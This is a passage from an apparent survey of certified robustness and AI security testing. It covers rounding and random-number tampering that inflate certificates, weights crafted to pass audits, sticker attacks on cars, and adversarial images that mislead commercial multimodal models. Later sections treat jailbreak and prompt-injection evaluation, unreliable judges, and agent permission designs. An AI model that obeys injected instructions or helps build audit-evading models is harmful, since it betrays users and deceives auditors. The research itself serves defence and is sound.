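The trace is even clearer in an image, because the classifier can check every pixel value. Voráček and Hein built a classifier for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, sorted into two groups. Smoothing gave it 100% certified accuracy at a radius of 3, although every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a company with a leaked test set could use such a classifier for the auditor's images and an ordinary network for everything else.

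Nobody has clearly shown the same problem in an ordinary classifier. An early version of the study by Jin and colleagues reported a successful attack on smoothing, but Voráček and Hein could not reproduce it. They suggest that chance may explain the result, because Jin and colleagues seem to have tried many altered images and counted any majority for the wrong class as a success. If the true share of votes for the original class is 51%, the wrong class will win a vote over 1,000 noisy copies about a quarter of the time. Trying ten such images gives about a 95% chance of at least one apparent success. Voráček and Hein don't rule out that the attack is real, and argue that a real attack would make a repair more necessary.

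Their repair avoids floating-point noise. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the program draws each noisy pixel directly as a whole number, by comparing a random 64-bit integer with thresholds computed in advance to high precision. Because the noisy pixels are whole numbers, they contain no rounding errors that could show which image they came from. In the example above, the repaired procedure certifies a radius of only 0.6, which doesn't reach the point 0.82 away.

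The repair adds very little computing time if the program reuses the same noise for all images. On CIFAR-10, certification then took 9.87 seconds per image instead of 9.82. It took 31.70 seconds when the program drew new noise for each image. On 500 test images, the certified accuracy of one network never differed by more than 0.4 percentage points between the two procedures. For inputs made of whole numbers, there is little reason to use the older procedure.

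### Corrupted random numbers

The repaired procedure still assumes that its random bits are fair. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) examined what happens if an attacker tampers with the random-number generator. They modified the default generator of NumPy, a widely used Python library, and certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.25.

In the most effective version, the generator turned every negative noise value positive. The certified radius grew by at least half for 28% of images, and by a factor of 81 for one. That image must have started with a radius below 0.01, because the largest radius that 10,000 votes can certify at this σ is about 0.8. This version is also easy to detect, since the Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard check of whether numbers follow a normal distribution, rejected the noise with near certainty.

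A subtler version occasionally pulled a noise value towards 0. With less noise the base classifier errs less often, but the formula still uses the original σ, so the certified radius comes out too large. The radius grew by at least half for about 7% of images, and the largest increase was sixfold. The altered noise passed the Shapiro–Wilk normality test at the usual threshold of 0.01.

Dahiya and colleagues also applied the tests that NIST recommends for random number generators used in cryptography. Three of these tests detected the subtle version, but only on sequences longer than 100,000 bits, though NIST recommends a minimum of only 100 bits for them. A one-time check could easily use longer sequences, but continuous testing would be harder because the full set of tests takes hours.

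The experiments measured how much the radii grew but did not check whether the enlarged balls contained adversarial examples. They also assume an attacker who can rewrite NumPy on the certifying machine. Such an attacker could make the program report a false radius directly, and the main advantage of corrupting the noise instead is that it is harder to notice. As a precedent, Dahiya and colleagues cite the backdoor that the US National Security Agency placed in a random-number generator that companies then used for encryption.

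### When the verified network is not the deployed one

The program that runs can differ from the verified network in more than rounding. Developers usually write and train a network in a library such as PyTorch, then export it to an exchange format such as ONNX for the verifier. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes how this step can change the computation. Some exporters record only the operations the network performs in one run, so they can miss a branch it would take on other inputs. The meaning of an operation can also differ between versions of the format.

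Suppose a layer averages three neighbouring values, and at the edge of the image the window covers 6, 6 and an added zero. A program that includes the zero in the average gets 4, and one that leaves it out gets 6. If the verifier uses one rule and the deployed program uses the other, the certificate is valid for a different network from the one deployed. The exported file would still load and run, so the developer might not notice.

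TorchLean tries to close this gap by defining the network once in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. A developer writes the model in a PyTorch-like style, and TorchLean turns it into a graph of basic operations with exact definitions. It uses that graph to run the network, train it and bound its outputs. Each array's shape is part of its type, so Lean rejects a model whose layers have incompatible shapes. When an outside verifier supplies a certificate, Lean checks it against the same graph.

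The same definitions also work with exact numbers, 32-bit floating-point numbers or intervals, so a developer can state which arithmetic a proof assumes. But fast execution on graphics processors still relies on unverified code, which George and colleagues mark as an outside component. If a company proves a property in TorchLean and then deploys the model in another library, there is again a gap between the proof and the program that runs.

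After training a network, developers often convert it to 16-bit or even smaller numbers to save memory and time. A certificate for the 32-bit version doesn't apply to the converted network, and neither Murray's certifier nor ERAN could certify anything in 16-bit arithmetic.

Jia and Rinard propose designing the network so that the program can correct rounding errors. If every input to a layer is a multiple of one fixed number and every weight is a multiple of another, the exact result must be a multiple of the product of those two numbers. If that product is 0.01 and the rounding error is below 0.005, a computed value of 0.2334 must have an exact value of 0.23, so the program can correct it. Every implementation then agrees with the verifier. But researchers know much less about training robust networks with such restrictions.

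### What the attacker has to control

An attacker who can only choose inputs gains little from rounding, as long as the network runs in 32-bit arithmetic and its developer trained it honestly. The false certificates found under these conditions were for inputs at the edge of what the verifier could prove, or for radii of about a millionth. If rounding lets an attack succeed with a change of exactly 0.1, the attacker could probably have succeeded without it by using a change of 0.1000001.

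Rounding becomes a serious problem when an attacker controls the weights. This threat is realistic, because a company may download a model from a stranger, or an auditor may certify a network whose developer wants it to pass. Looking for suspicious weights is not enough. The million in Murray's networks is easy to see, but Jia and Rinard point out that an attacker can replace one extreme factor with several layers that each multiply by an ordinary number such as 10 or 0.1. Bounding the rounding error is a better defence because it doesn't depend on recognising the trick.

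Szász and colleagues' triggers also require the attacker to control the weights, but not the environment. The attacker only has to know how the victim will run the network, or wait for the victim to change the number of images processed at once. An auditor who tests the network on one machine could measure 98.11% accuracy and certify a model that fails on nearly every image elsewhere. Jia and Rinard ask developers of verifiers to state which implementations their results cover. For a network from an untrusted source, the certificate should therefore name the number format, library and hardware, and the user should run the network only on that combination.

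## Whether the certified region covers what attackers do

A certificate can be true, and hold for the program that actually runs, but cover changes that no attacker would choose. Every certificate specifies a norm and a radius, but attackers aren't limited to changes within them and use whatever works with the least effort or expense. Researchers disagree about how much this mismatch matters.

### From one norm to another

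Randomized smoothing and most Lipschitz networks give certificates in the ℓ2 norm, but most attack tests on images use ℓ∞. Cullen and colleagues give a rule for converting between norms. Suppose a verifier has certified an input with d values out to a distance r in the ℓp norm, and the attacker's limit is in the ℓq norm. According to their Theorem 2, adversarial examples may exist as soon as the attacker can make changes larger than

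min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) · r

An ℓ2 certificate of radius r covers every change an ℓ∞ attacker can make only if the attacker can change each of the image's d values by at most r/√d. Changing all d values by δ moves the image a distance of δ√d in ℓ2, and this distance must be at most r.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees robustness to ℓ∞ changes of only 0.5/√3,072 = 0.009, or 2.3/255. An ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the same radius guarantees only 0.33/255, which is less than one intensity step in an 8-bit file. The certificate would cover a one-step change to any 16,256 of the values, about 11%, but not to all of them at once.

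| Certified ℓ2 radius | Guaranteed ℓ∞ change, CIFAR-10 | Guaranteed ℓ∞ change, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (36/255) | 0.65/255 | 0.09/255 |
| 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.33/255 |
| 1 | 4.6/255 | 0.66/255 |
| 1.74 | 8/255 | 1.1/255 |
| 12.2 | 56/255 | 8/255 |

To cover the usual test limit of 8/255, a certificate needs an ℓ2 radius of about 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet. With 100,000 votes, randomized smoothing cannot certify a radius above 3.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A radius of 12.2 would therefore require a σ of at least 3.2, which is more than three times the range from black to white.

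Converting an ℓ∞ certificate to an ℓ2 one also gives a weak guarantee. An ℓ∞ certificate for 8/255 guarantees robustness only to ℓ2 changes of up to 8/255, or about 0.031, because an attacker with an ℓ2 limit can put the whole change into a single input value.

The network may withstand larger perturbations than its certificate guarantees, but a buyer who reads "certified radius 0.5" and expects an ℓ∞ attacker could easily overestimate the guarantee if the radius is measured in another norm. Cullen and colleagues recommend designing certificates for the norm that the expected attacker would use.

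### Changes that small balls miss

Some changes that people hardly notice are very large in every norm. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of moving a picture sideways by one pixel. Where a white letter meets a black background, the shift turns some pixels from black to white, an ℓ∞ change about 32 times as large as 8/255.

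Lighting has a similar effect. Raising every value of an ImageNet picture by a tenth of the full range changes the picture by 25.5/255 in ℓ∞ and 38.8 in ℓ2. A larger ball doesn't solve the problem, because an ℓ2 ball of radius 38.8 would also contain every picture made by painting over a square of 22 × 22 pixels, which could hide a small object entirely. A model that gave the same answer throughout that ball would sometimes be wrong.

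A sticker changes few pixels, but it can change them completely. Rewording a text doesn't fit a norm ball, because words have no numerical scale like brightness. Researchers have instead built text certificates based on the number of symbols inserted, deleted or replaced.

Researchers have also built certificates for stickers, which they call patches. In 2020 Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published one based on voting. Their system classifies each narrow vertical band of the picture separately and answers with the most common class. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, so it has 32 possible bands if they wrap around the edge. If each band is 4 pixels wide, a patch 5 pixels wide touches at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of them. At worst, the attacker moves all eight votes from the leading class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 16. A patch of that width therefore can't change an answer that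 leads by more than 16 votes, whatever the patch looks like and wherever the attacker puts it.

Levine and Feizi certified about 57.6% of CIFAR-10 images against a patch of 5 × 5 pixels, with 83.8% accuracy on unaltered images. In 2022 Chong Xiang, Saeed Mahloujifar and Prateek Mittal certified 62.1% on ImageNet, with 83.9% accuracy on unaltered images. Their method, PatchCleanser, covers parts of the picture and compares the answers. These results are much better than the 41.2% that Hu and colleagues' Lipschitz network certified on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. But the 62.1% applies only to a single square patch covering at most 2% of an otherwise unchanged picture, so the guarantee excludes larger stickers.

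In 2021, Linyi Li and colleagues certified 30.4% of ImageNet pictures against rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction. They checked many closely spaced angles and bounded how far the picture could move in ℓ2 between neighbouring angles, so that an ordinary smoothing certificate covered each gap. This supports Mangal and colleagues' argument that other kinds of certificate build on methods for norm balls. The guarantee covers only rotation of the flat image, though, and moving a camera around an object also changes the perspective and shading.

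### Which attackers need a small change

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what their input has to preserve, looking for those who would have to stay inside a small ball.

| What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| A given original, with no visible difference | No compelling example found |
| The content of a given original | Streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
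| An ordinary appearance | A disguise that a guard would not question |
| A certain kind of content | Spam, or malware that still works |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Well over fifty papers on defences assumed that the attacker is given a random image and can change it only slightly. This assumption is closest to the first row, the only one without a realistic example. In the boxing case, the viewers want the attacker to succeed, so they will tolerate a cropped picture or a wide border. Spammers often draw an image from scratch, so there is no original to measure its distance from.

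Many of those papers cited a subtly altered stop sign as their motivation. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could knock the sign over or cover it with a bag. Either attack works on every model and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Wind also knocks signs over, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. They doubt that a sign classifier should give up accuracy on ordinary signs to gain robustness to invisible changes.

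The argument is about security, and Gilmer and colleagues accept that there may be other reasons to study small changes. It also depends on which systems exist, and they searched for a realistic example among the products of 2018.

### The record of real attacks

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm, and found none that resulted from adversarial examples.

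Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about 9,000 phishing pages, and experts had to check them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the others, they found tricks that had been known for decades.

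This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones, because the sample contained only pages on which the detector was uncertain. A strong attack would have made the detector confidently wrong, so the page would never have reached the experts. Apruzzese and colleagues say in their presentation that they "cannot prove it (yet)" on the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

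Public records of AI security incidents are also sparse. Grosse and colleagues, in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, combined earlier reports with newly collected ones and had only 32 incidents, and the published reports often lacked important details. For network intrusion detection systems, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of attackers using gradients, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it is not independent confirmation.

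An attacker can also find adversarial examples without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps the most effective ones. A certificate would cover this attack too if the changes stayed within the certified region.

Real systems also have more parts than the model. Facebook's spam detection has several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques, and the first layers block attackers who send many queries. An attacker has to get past every layer and doesn't get an immediate answer. A robustness figure for one model may therefore be a poor measure of the whole system's robustness, which could be higher or lower.

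In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris reviewed eight cases that others had described as real attacks on machine learning. Several were academic demonstrations. In one case with a real victim, criminals in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a tax office's face recognition check, and obtained $77 million with fraudulent invoices. They did not need to make a small change to anyone's picture. In another case, researchers got malicious files past Cylance's antivirus product by adding harmless-looking text to them. The added text could be long, provided the malware still ran.

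Neither review describes an attacker defeating a certified defence in use, or a defence that had passed a careful adaptive test. We can infer very little from this about how strong these defences are, because few organisations use certified models and victims have reasons to stay silent.

### Road signs and commercial cars

Tests on commercial products can partly fill this gap. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition, though this is evidence about only one system.

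Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from leading brands in the United States. They put stickers on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs, using published designs meant to hide the signs from the cars' cameras. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car, 28 had no effect, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against models that the attacker had not seen. Poor reproduction of the attacks doesn't explain the difference, because on the academic models used in the original papers, two of the three attacks performed about as well as reported and the third did better.

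In the combinations that worked, the attack succeeded every time. One of them had a reported success rate below 20% in its original paper, so academic results both overstated and understated how well attacks worked.

Wang and colleagues found that a likely reason for the failures was that once a car has recognised a sign, it keeps it in memory until it has driven past. To hide a sign, an attacker therefore has to prevent the car from recognising it at every moment when it otherwise could. If there are ten such moments and the sticker works 90% of the time at each, independently, the probability that it hides the sign throughout is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

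The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. One mistake is enough, so a fake sign with a 10% chance of working at each of ten moments has a 65% chance of succeeding. The road tests covered only attacks that hide signs, so the 6.67% figure is not evidence of safety against fake ones. The stickers were also large and plainly visible, so a norm-ball certificate with a small radius would not have covered them.

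### Altered pictures and commercial AI models

People now ask multimodal models, which accept both text and pictures, whether a photograph is genuine or which product to buy. This newer use of AI gives attackers a reason to make small changes, because a slightly altered picture still looks ordinary to the user while the model responds as if it were a different picture.

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, tested this on commercial models available in spring 2026. Without access to the models' internals, they prepared the pictures on publicly available models. Most changes were no larger than 8/255 in ℓ∞. In one experiment, they altered eight photographs of well-known historical events and asked each model five times whether the event was real. In another, they made 90 pictures by altering portraits of ten public figures so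 that each person resembled, to the model, each of the other nine in turn.

| Model | Called the event fake | Named the attacker's choice | Failed to name the right person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | Declined to name people | Declined to name people |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
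| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | Declined to name people | Declined to name people |

The results for the historical photographs are hard to interpret because the files had in fact been altered. When Zhang and colleagues showed models an original and an altered picture side by side, the models could identify the altered one from its visible noise. Some "fake" answers may therefore have been caused by the noise. A comparison with random noise of the same size would help to test this.

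An image generator that refused every request to edit photographs of ten public figures accepted 86% of the same requests after the pictures were altered. When Zhang and colleagues altered the picture of a $50 watch, all the models they tested recommended it over a $440 one. Given an altered picture of the package, five of six models described an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects as safe to take in pregnancy every time they were asked. That attack needed a change of 32/255 because the models could read the text on the package.

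When limited to changes of at most 4/255, the attacks almost never made the models name the person the attacker had chosen. Altering only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article had no effect, because the models read the text around it. Long answers sometimes mentioned what the model had identified in the image, which could warn an attentive user. Zhang and colleagues report no criminal use of these attacks and discuss it only as a possibility.

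Their study still answers much of the objection from 2018. The attacker needs the picture to look ordinary, so they can't do the equivalent of knocking over the stop sign. A small ball describes this attacker fairly well, and most of the successful changes were within the limit that researchers have used in tests for years. The case doesn't perfectly match the first row of Gilmer and colleagues' table, because the user usually has no original to compare and may overlook some visible noise.

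Existing certificates offer little help here. In a 224 × 224 pixel image, changing every pixel value by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 12.2, far larger than the radii researchers have certified on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no current defence is at once provable, robust in practice and able to scale to such models.

### What failing a small test reveals

Mangal and colleagues give another reason to care about small changes, whatever attackers do. A model might label a picture of a cat "dog" because it contains a tennis ball, which often appears with dogs in the training pictures. They argue that an adversarial example exposes the same kind of fault. The added noise means nothing to a person, so a model that changes its answer because of it must be relying on something it shouldn't. They also cite work on camera-based control systems in which models were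 more often right on inputs where they were robust.

Failing the test is a reasonable warning about a model, but it doesn't help much in choosing between ordinary models, because nearly all of them fail. Passing is also limited evidence of robustness, since a model that withstands every change of 8/255 may still fail when someone tilts the picture.

Whether the fault is worth fixing depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm they do. Raff and colleagues give a rule for when every error is equally harmful. If an ordinary model has accuracy A and a share p of its inputs are attacks that always succeed, a robust model is worth using only if it loses less than A × p in accuracy. With 95% accuracy and attacks on 1% of inputs, the robust model must be more than 94.05% accurate.

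The networks certified on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 are far from meeting this condition. They are about 57% accurate, compared with well over 90% for ordinary networks, so more than a third of all inputs would have to be attacks to meet it. The rule also assumes that attacks on the robust model succeed no more often than the model errs on ordinary inputs. The narrower certified network fails on about 64% of images under attack, which raises the required share to about half.

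The conclusion can reverse when a successful attack costs more than an ordinary error. If it costs 100 times as much, the developer in the first example could accept a robust model with only 47% accuracy. Raff and colleagues therefore advise most companies to start with cheaper protections, such as requiring a second form of identification. They recommend robust models mainly for governments, banks and companies that supply models for many customers to build into their own products. They also see few alternatives to robust models for products like Cylance's, which attackers can buy and take apart at home.

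## Testing and certifying defences of language models

Companies train language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. Models that work as agents, reading emails and web pages and using tools for a user, can also be attacked through malicious instructions put into the data they will read. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls such attacks agent hijacking or indirect prompt injection.

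Defences against these attacks are harder to test than image classifiers. An image attack has to stay within a stated distance of the original, but Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, point out that researchers have no agreed measure of how difficult a language model is to break and usually just count how often existing attacks succeed. The attacks also take a lot of compute. GCG, a widely used automatic attack, needs 256,000 forward passes through the model per prompt at its default settings, while AttackBench, the comparison of image attacks described earlier, allowed 2,000 passes per image on much smaller networks.

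Testers also have to decide whether an attack succeeded. An image classifier's answer is right or wrong, but deciding whether a page of text is harmful takes judgement. Having people read every answer costs too much, so testers usually rely on another language model, called a judge.

### Small prompt sets and inconsistent settings

The usual test sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and some researchers use as few as 40 of them. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. A ten-point difference between two defences tested on 150 prompts each would not be statistically significant. The prompts are also mostly short, similar to each other and in English, so the results may not hold for long conversations or other languages.

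A small test can still show that a defence is weak, as Beyer and colleagues acknowledge. If an attack succeeds on all 50 prompts in a random sample, we can be 95% confident that its true success rate is above 94%.

Weak optimisation makes models look safer than they are. Many automatic attacks steer the model towards a fixed target answer supplied with the test set. A model that would naturally phrase its answer differently is harder to steer towards that target, so it appears more robust. Testers also tend to record only the model's most likely answer, but deployed models choose among likely words at random and may give a harmful answer on some runs.

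Small differences in code also change an attack's measured success rate. When Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 2, the rate was 91% when the code handled an invisible whitespace token correctly and 63% when it didn't. On Llama 3.1, reasonable choices of prompt format, number precision and token filter gave rates from 71% to 85%. Without the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, the rate was 47%.

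As with image defences, tests are most misleading when testers do not adapt their attacks to the defence. According to *The Attacker Moves Second*, most of twelve recent defences failed more than 90% of the time under adaptive testing, although the majority were originally reported to have near-zero attack success rates. Similarly, CAISI found that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, but the attack success rate rose dramatically when testers developed new attacks for it.

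### Judges that make mistakes

A reported attack success shows a weakness in a language model only if the judge was right to label the answer harmful. Beyer and colleagues had two common judges assess the same 5.27 million answers, which came from 10 attacks on 25 models. The two judges' success rates differed by up to 25 percentage points for a single attack and up to 24 points for a single model. They also re-examined a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful prompts. With an automatic judge, o1 resisted about 87.5% of the prompts and Claude 78.9%, a highly significant difference. With human labels, the figures were 92% and 90%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

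False positives, which are harmless answers that the judge labels harmful, become more likely as an attack makes more attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, an attack that produces 100 harmless answers has a 63% chance of being wrongly counted as successful at least once.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automatic judges with 6,642 human labels. All the labelled answers came from attacks that one automatic judge had counted as successful. People found only 1,437 of them harmful, which is 22% by the paper's counts, though its stated percentages differ. Four other judges assessed a balanced sample of these answers and did little better than chance. They would probably do better on ordinary answers, because the sample excludes the obvious refusals that the first judge had recognised. But the flagged answers determine an attack's reported success rate. Using several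 judges did not solve the problem, because for some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a successful attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts partial compliance as harmful, even if the model's instructions would not work. *JailMeter* (2026) requires a complete answer that fits the malicious request. By that standard, one of the eight evaluation methods it compared found 98.6% of the real successes, but only 29.1% of the answers it flagged were real, so it would report about 339 successes for every 100 real ones. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) concludes that reported success can depend more on the judge than on the attack, although it tested only fairly small models.

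Judges can therefore make a defence look worse than it is, while weak attacks make it look better. These errors may partly cancel out, but a reader can't tell whether they have from the attack success rate. Beyer and colleagues recommend that people check a sample of about 100 answers for every new attack or defence.

### What 100 failed attacks rule out

Suppose 100 attacks on a defence all fail, and the judge is always right. If each attack had an independent 3% chance of success, the probability of 100 failures would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The test therefore rules out success rates above about 3% at 95% confidence.

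If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, an attacker with 100 independent tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. To be confident that such an attacker has at most a 5% chance, a tester would have to show that the success rate per attempt is below about 0.05%, which takes roughly 5,800 attempts without a success.

According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If these were a random sample of the scenarios the model will face, attacks could still succeed in as many as 2.3% of them.

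However, real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates for different numbers of attempts, from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The last column is calculated from the single-attempt rate as if attempts were independent.

| Attempts | Measured success | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
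| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The success rate grew more slowly than it would have if the attempts were independent, probably because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. The 95% figure therefore illustrates the limits of small tests but does not predict how often real attacks would succeed. Repeated attempts still raised the success rate more than thirteenfold, so a single-attempt rate greatly understates the risk from a persistent attacker.

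An attack success rate of zero may also apply only to the setting tested. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, it was 57.1% by the 200th.

More attempts of the same kind don't show that a defence would stop a different kind of attack. After 6,000 attempts had failed in one case, Willison (2026) warned that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed. Statistically, 6,000 failures limit the success rate to about 0.05%, but only for attackers like those who took part.

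### Certificates for a few edits

Randomized smoothing also works for text, where the noise hides, replaces or deletes tokens (words or pieces of words). Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, apply it to a detector that scores requests from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). They certify that the detector will still flag a harmful request after an attacker replaces up to a stated number of tokens.

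In one version, the system hides each token with probability β and averages the detector's scores over many such copies. If the attacker replaces d tokens, the noise hides all of them with probability β^d. The copy then looks just like a copy of the original request. In the worst case, the detector scores every other copy 0. If the original request had an average score of p, the altered one therefore scores at least

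p − (1 − β^d)

With β = 0.1 and a perfect original score of 1, this lower bound is 0.1 for one replaced token, 0.01 for two and 0.0001 for four. A detector that flags requests only at an average score of 0.5 or higher could not certify even one replacement.

Chen and colleagues therefore set the threshold at 0.000046, so a request counts as harmful if at least about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies gets the top score. They chose this value using harmless prompts, but note that this does not establish how often the detector would flag harmless requests in general. With noise that replaces tokens at random, a detector built on GPT-4o reached an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens on 50 harmful requests. Each certificate required a million noisy copies. In a separate check, raising the threshold to 0.1 reduced the average radius to zero.

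A better proof could not extend the radius much for such short requests. Chen and colleagues estimated that an attacker could change only 2.12 tokens on average before the request might lose its harmful meaning, at which point the detector should stop flagging it. Yet an attacker could reword the whole request, changing far more than two tokens, and keep its meaning. The number of changed tokens is therefore a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed.

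In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) certify text classifiers against insertions and deletions as well as replacements. Their system deletes tokens at random. If the deletions remove everything the attacker added or changed, the remaining text could also have come from the original. The system deletes a larger share of the tokens in longer texts, because these can lose more and remain recognisable. On four tasks, including spam detection, this raised the average certified radius by more than 50% over earlier methods and reduced accuracy by at most 2%.

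Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Allowing just a few more replacements can produce an increase that large. For a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, going from five replacements to ten multiplies the number of possible texts by about 10³⁰. They acknowledge that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

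Some guarantees depend on an assumption about the attack. SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the model's responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out its original certificate, which assumes that the attack always stops working once at least k of its characters have changed. Under that assumption, the certificate gives the probability that the majority vote is safe. If each of ten copies has an 80% chance of being safe, at least half are safe 99.4% of the time. If the chance is 40%, this falls to 37%.

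*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes the assumption by letting a small share ε of the changed copies still work as jailbreaks. This is more realistic, but someone still has to estimate k and ε from known attacks, and the theorem would not apply to an attack that tolerates more changes.

### Bounds over a stated set of prompts

Statistical guarantees put an upper bound on how often a model gives harmful answers, either to one prompt or to prompts drawn from a stated distribution. They do not require a measure of distance between texts.

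Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, bound the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a single fixed prompt. The simplest method is to sample answers and compute a confidence interval. For 100 harmless answers, their two-sided interval gives an upper limit of 3.6%, slightly higher than the 3% above. They also search for harmful answers and add up the model's exact probabilities of producing them. If the search finds two answers with probabilities of 0.1% and 0.05%, the model's risk on that prompt is at least 0.15%. This lower bound has no sampling error, but it can only prove that a model is unsafe, and it still depends on the judge.

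*BEAVER* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to a distribution of prompts. In a privacy test, it counted a prompt as risky if the model had more than a 10% chance of revealing an email address from a leaked collection. Using 300 sampled prompts, it showed with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in the distribution were risky for each of five models.

Proving that a model is safe is harder. *Lumos* (2025) tested ten prompts, each with 50 randomly chosen jailbreaks, and computed lower and upper limits on the probability of a safe answer. The limits averaged 39% and 90% for Llama-3.2-3B, and 52% and 76% for Qwen3-4B. For one prompt, Llama's limits were 4% and 95%. Intervals this wide can fail to show whether a model's answers are mostly safe.

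*C-SafeGen* (2026) computes an upper limit on the risk of unsafe output that holds with a chosen probability, and can identify settings that keep the risk below a target. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for a model that oversees another model's answers. That guarantee holds only while the overseen model's weights, way of choosing words, system prompt and distribution of prompts stay the same. If a change affects the certified distribution, the developer has to compute the guarantee again.

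A developer can control the first three conditions but not which prompts an attacker sends. Suppose a certificate limits the risk to 1%, and a certain kind of prompt makes up 0.5% of the distribution. The model could fail on every prompt of that kind without violating the certificate, and an attacker could send only those prompts. Statistical guarantees are therefore better suited to ordinary use, or to a fixed set of known attacks, than to an attacker who adapts.

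### Limiting what an agent can do

Developers of agents can also limit the harm an injected instruction can cause, on the assumption that one will sometimes fool the model. If an agent has permission to read emails but not to send them, no instruction hidden in an email can make it forward the user's mail. This guarantee holds however the attack is worded, and it doesn't require a judge or a measure of distance.

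CaMeL, a case study in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), uses one language model to plan the task from the user's request alone and another, which cannot use tools, to read untrusted data. A separate program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a security policy before every tool call. For example, it could refuse to pay an account whose number came from an email. CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, while completing about as many tasks as before. Microsoft's FIDES also controls how information flows through an agent, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

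*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) enforces an agent's permissions in the operating system. It runs the agent on seL4, a small kernel with a mathematical proof that its code is correct, and the agent can call only the functions it has permission to use. In tests on AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, the model was still shown every function but could use only the permitted ones.

These designs assume that the program enforcing the rules is correct and that the rules are good. In the seL4 test, the permissions came from AgentDojo's reference solutions, so the testers knew in advance which functions each task needed. A developer of a general assistant has to guess, and may grant too many permissions to keep the agent useful. An attacker can still misuse any function that the task requires, unless a rule also restricts the data passed to it. Permissions also don't stop a hidden instruction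 from making the agent write a false summary, which the user may then act on.

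## Legal and commercial certification that rests on attack tests

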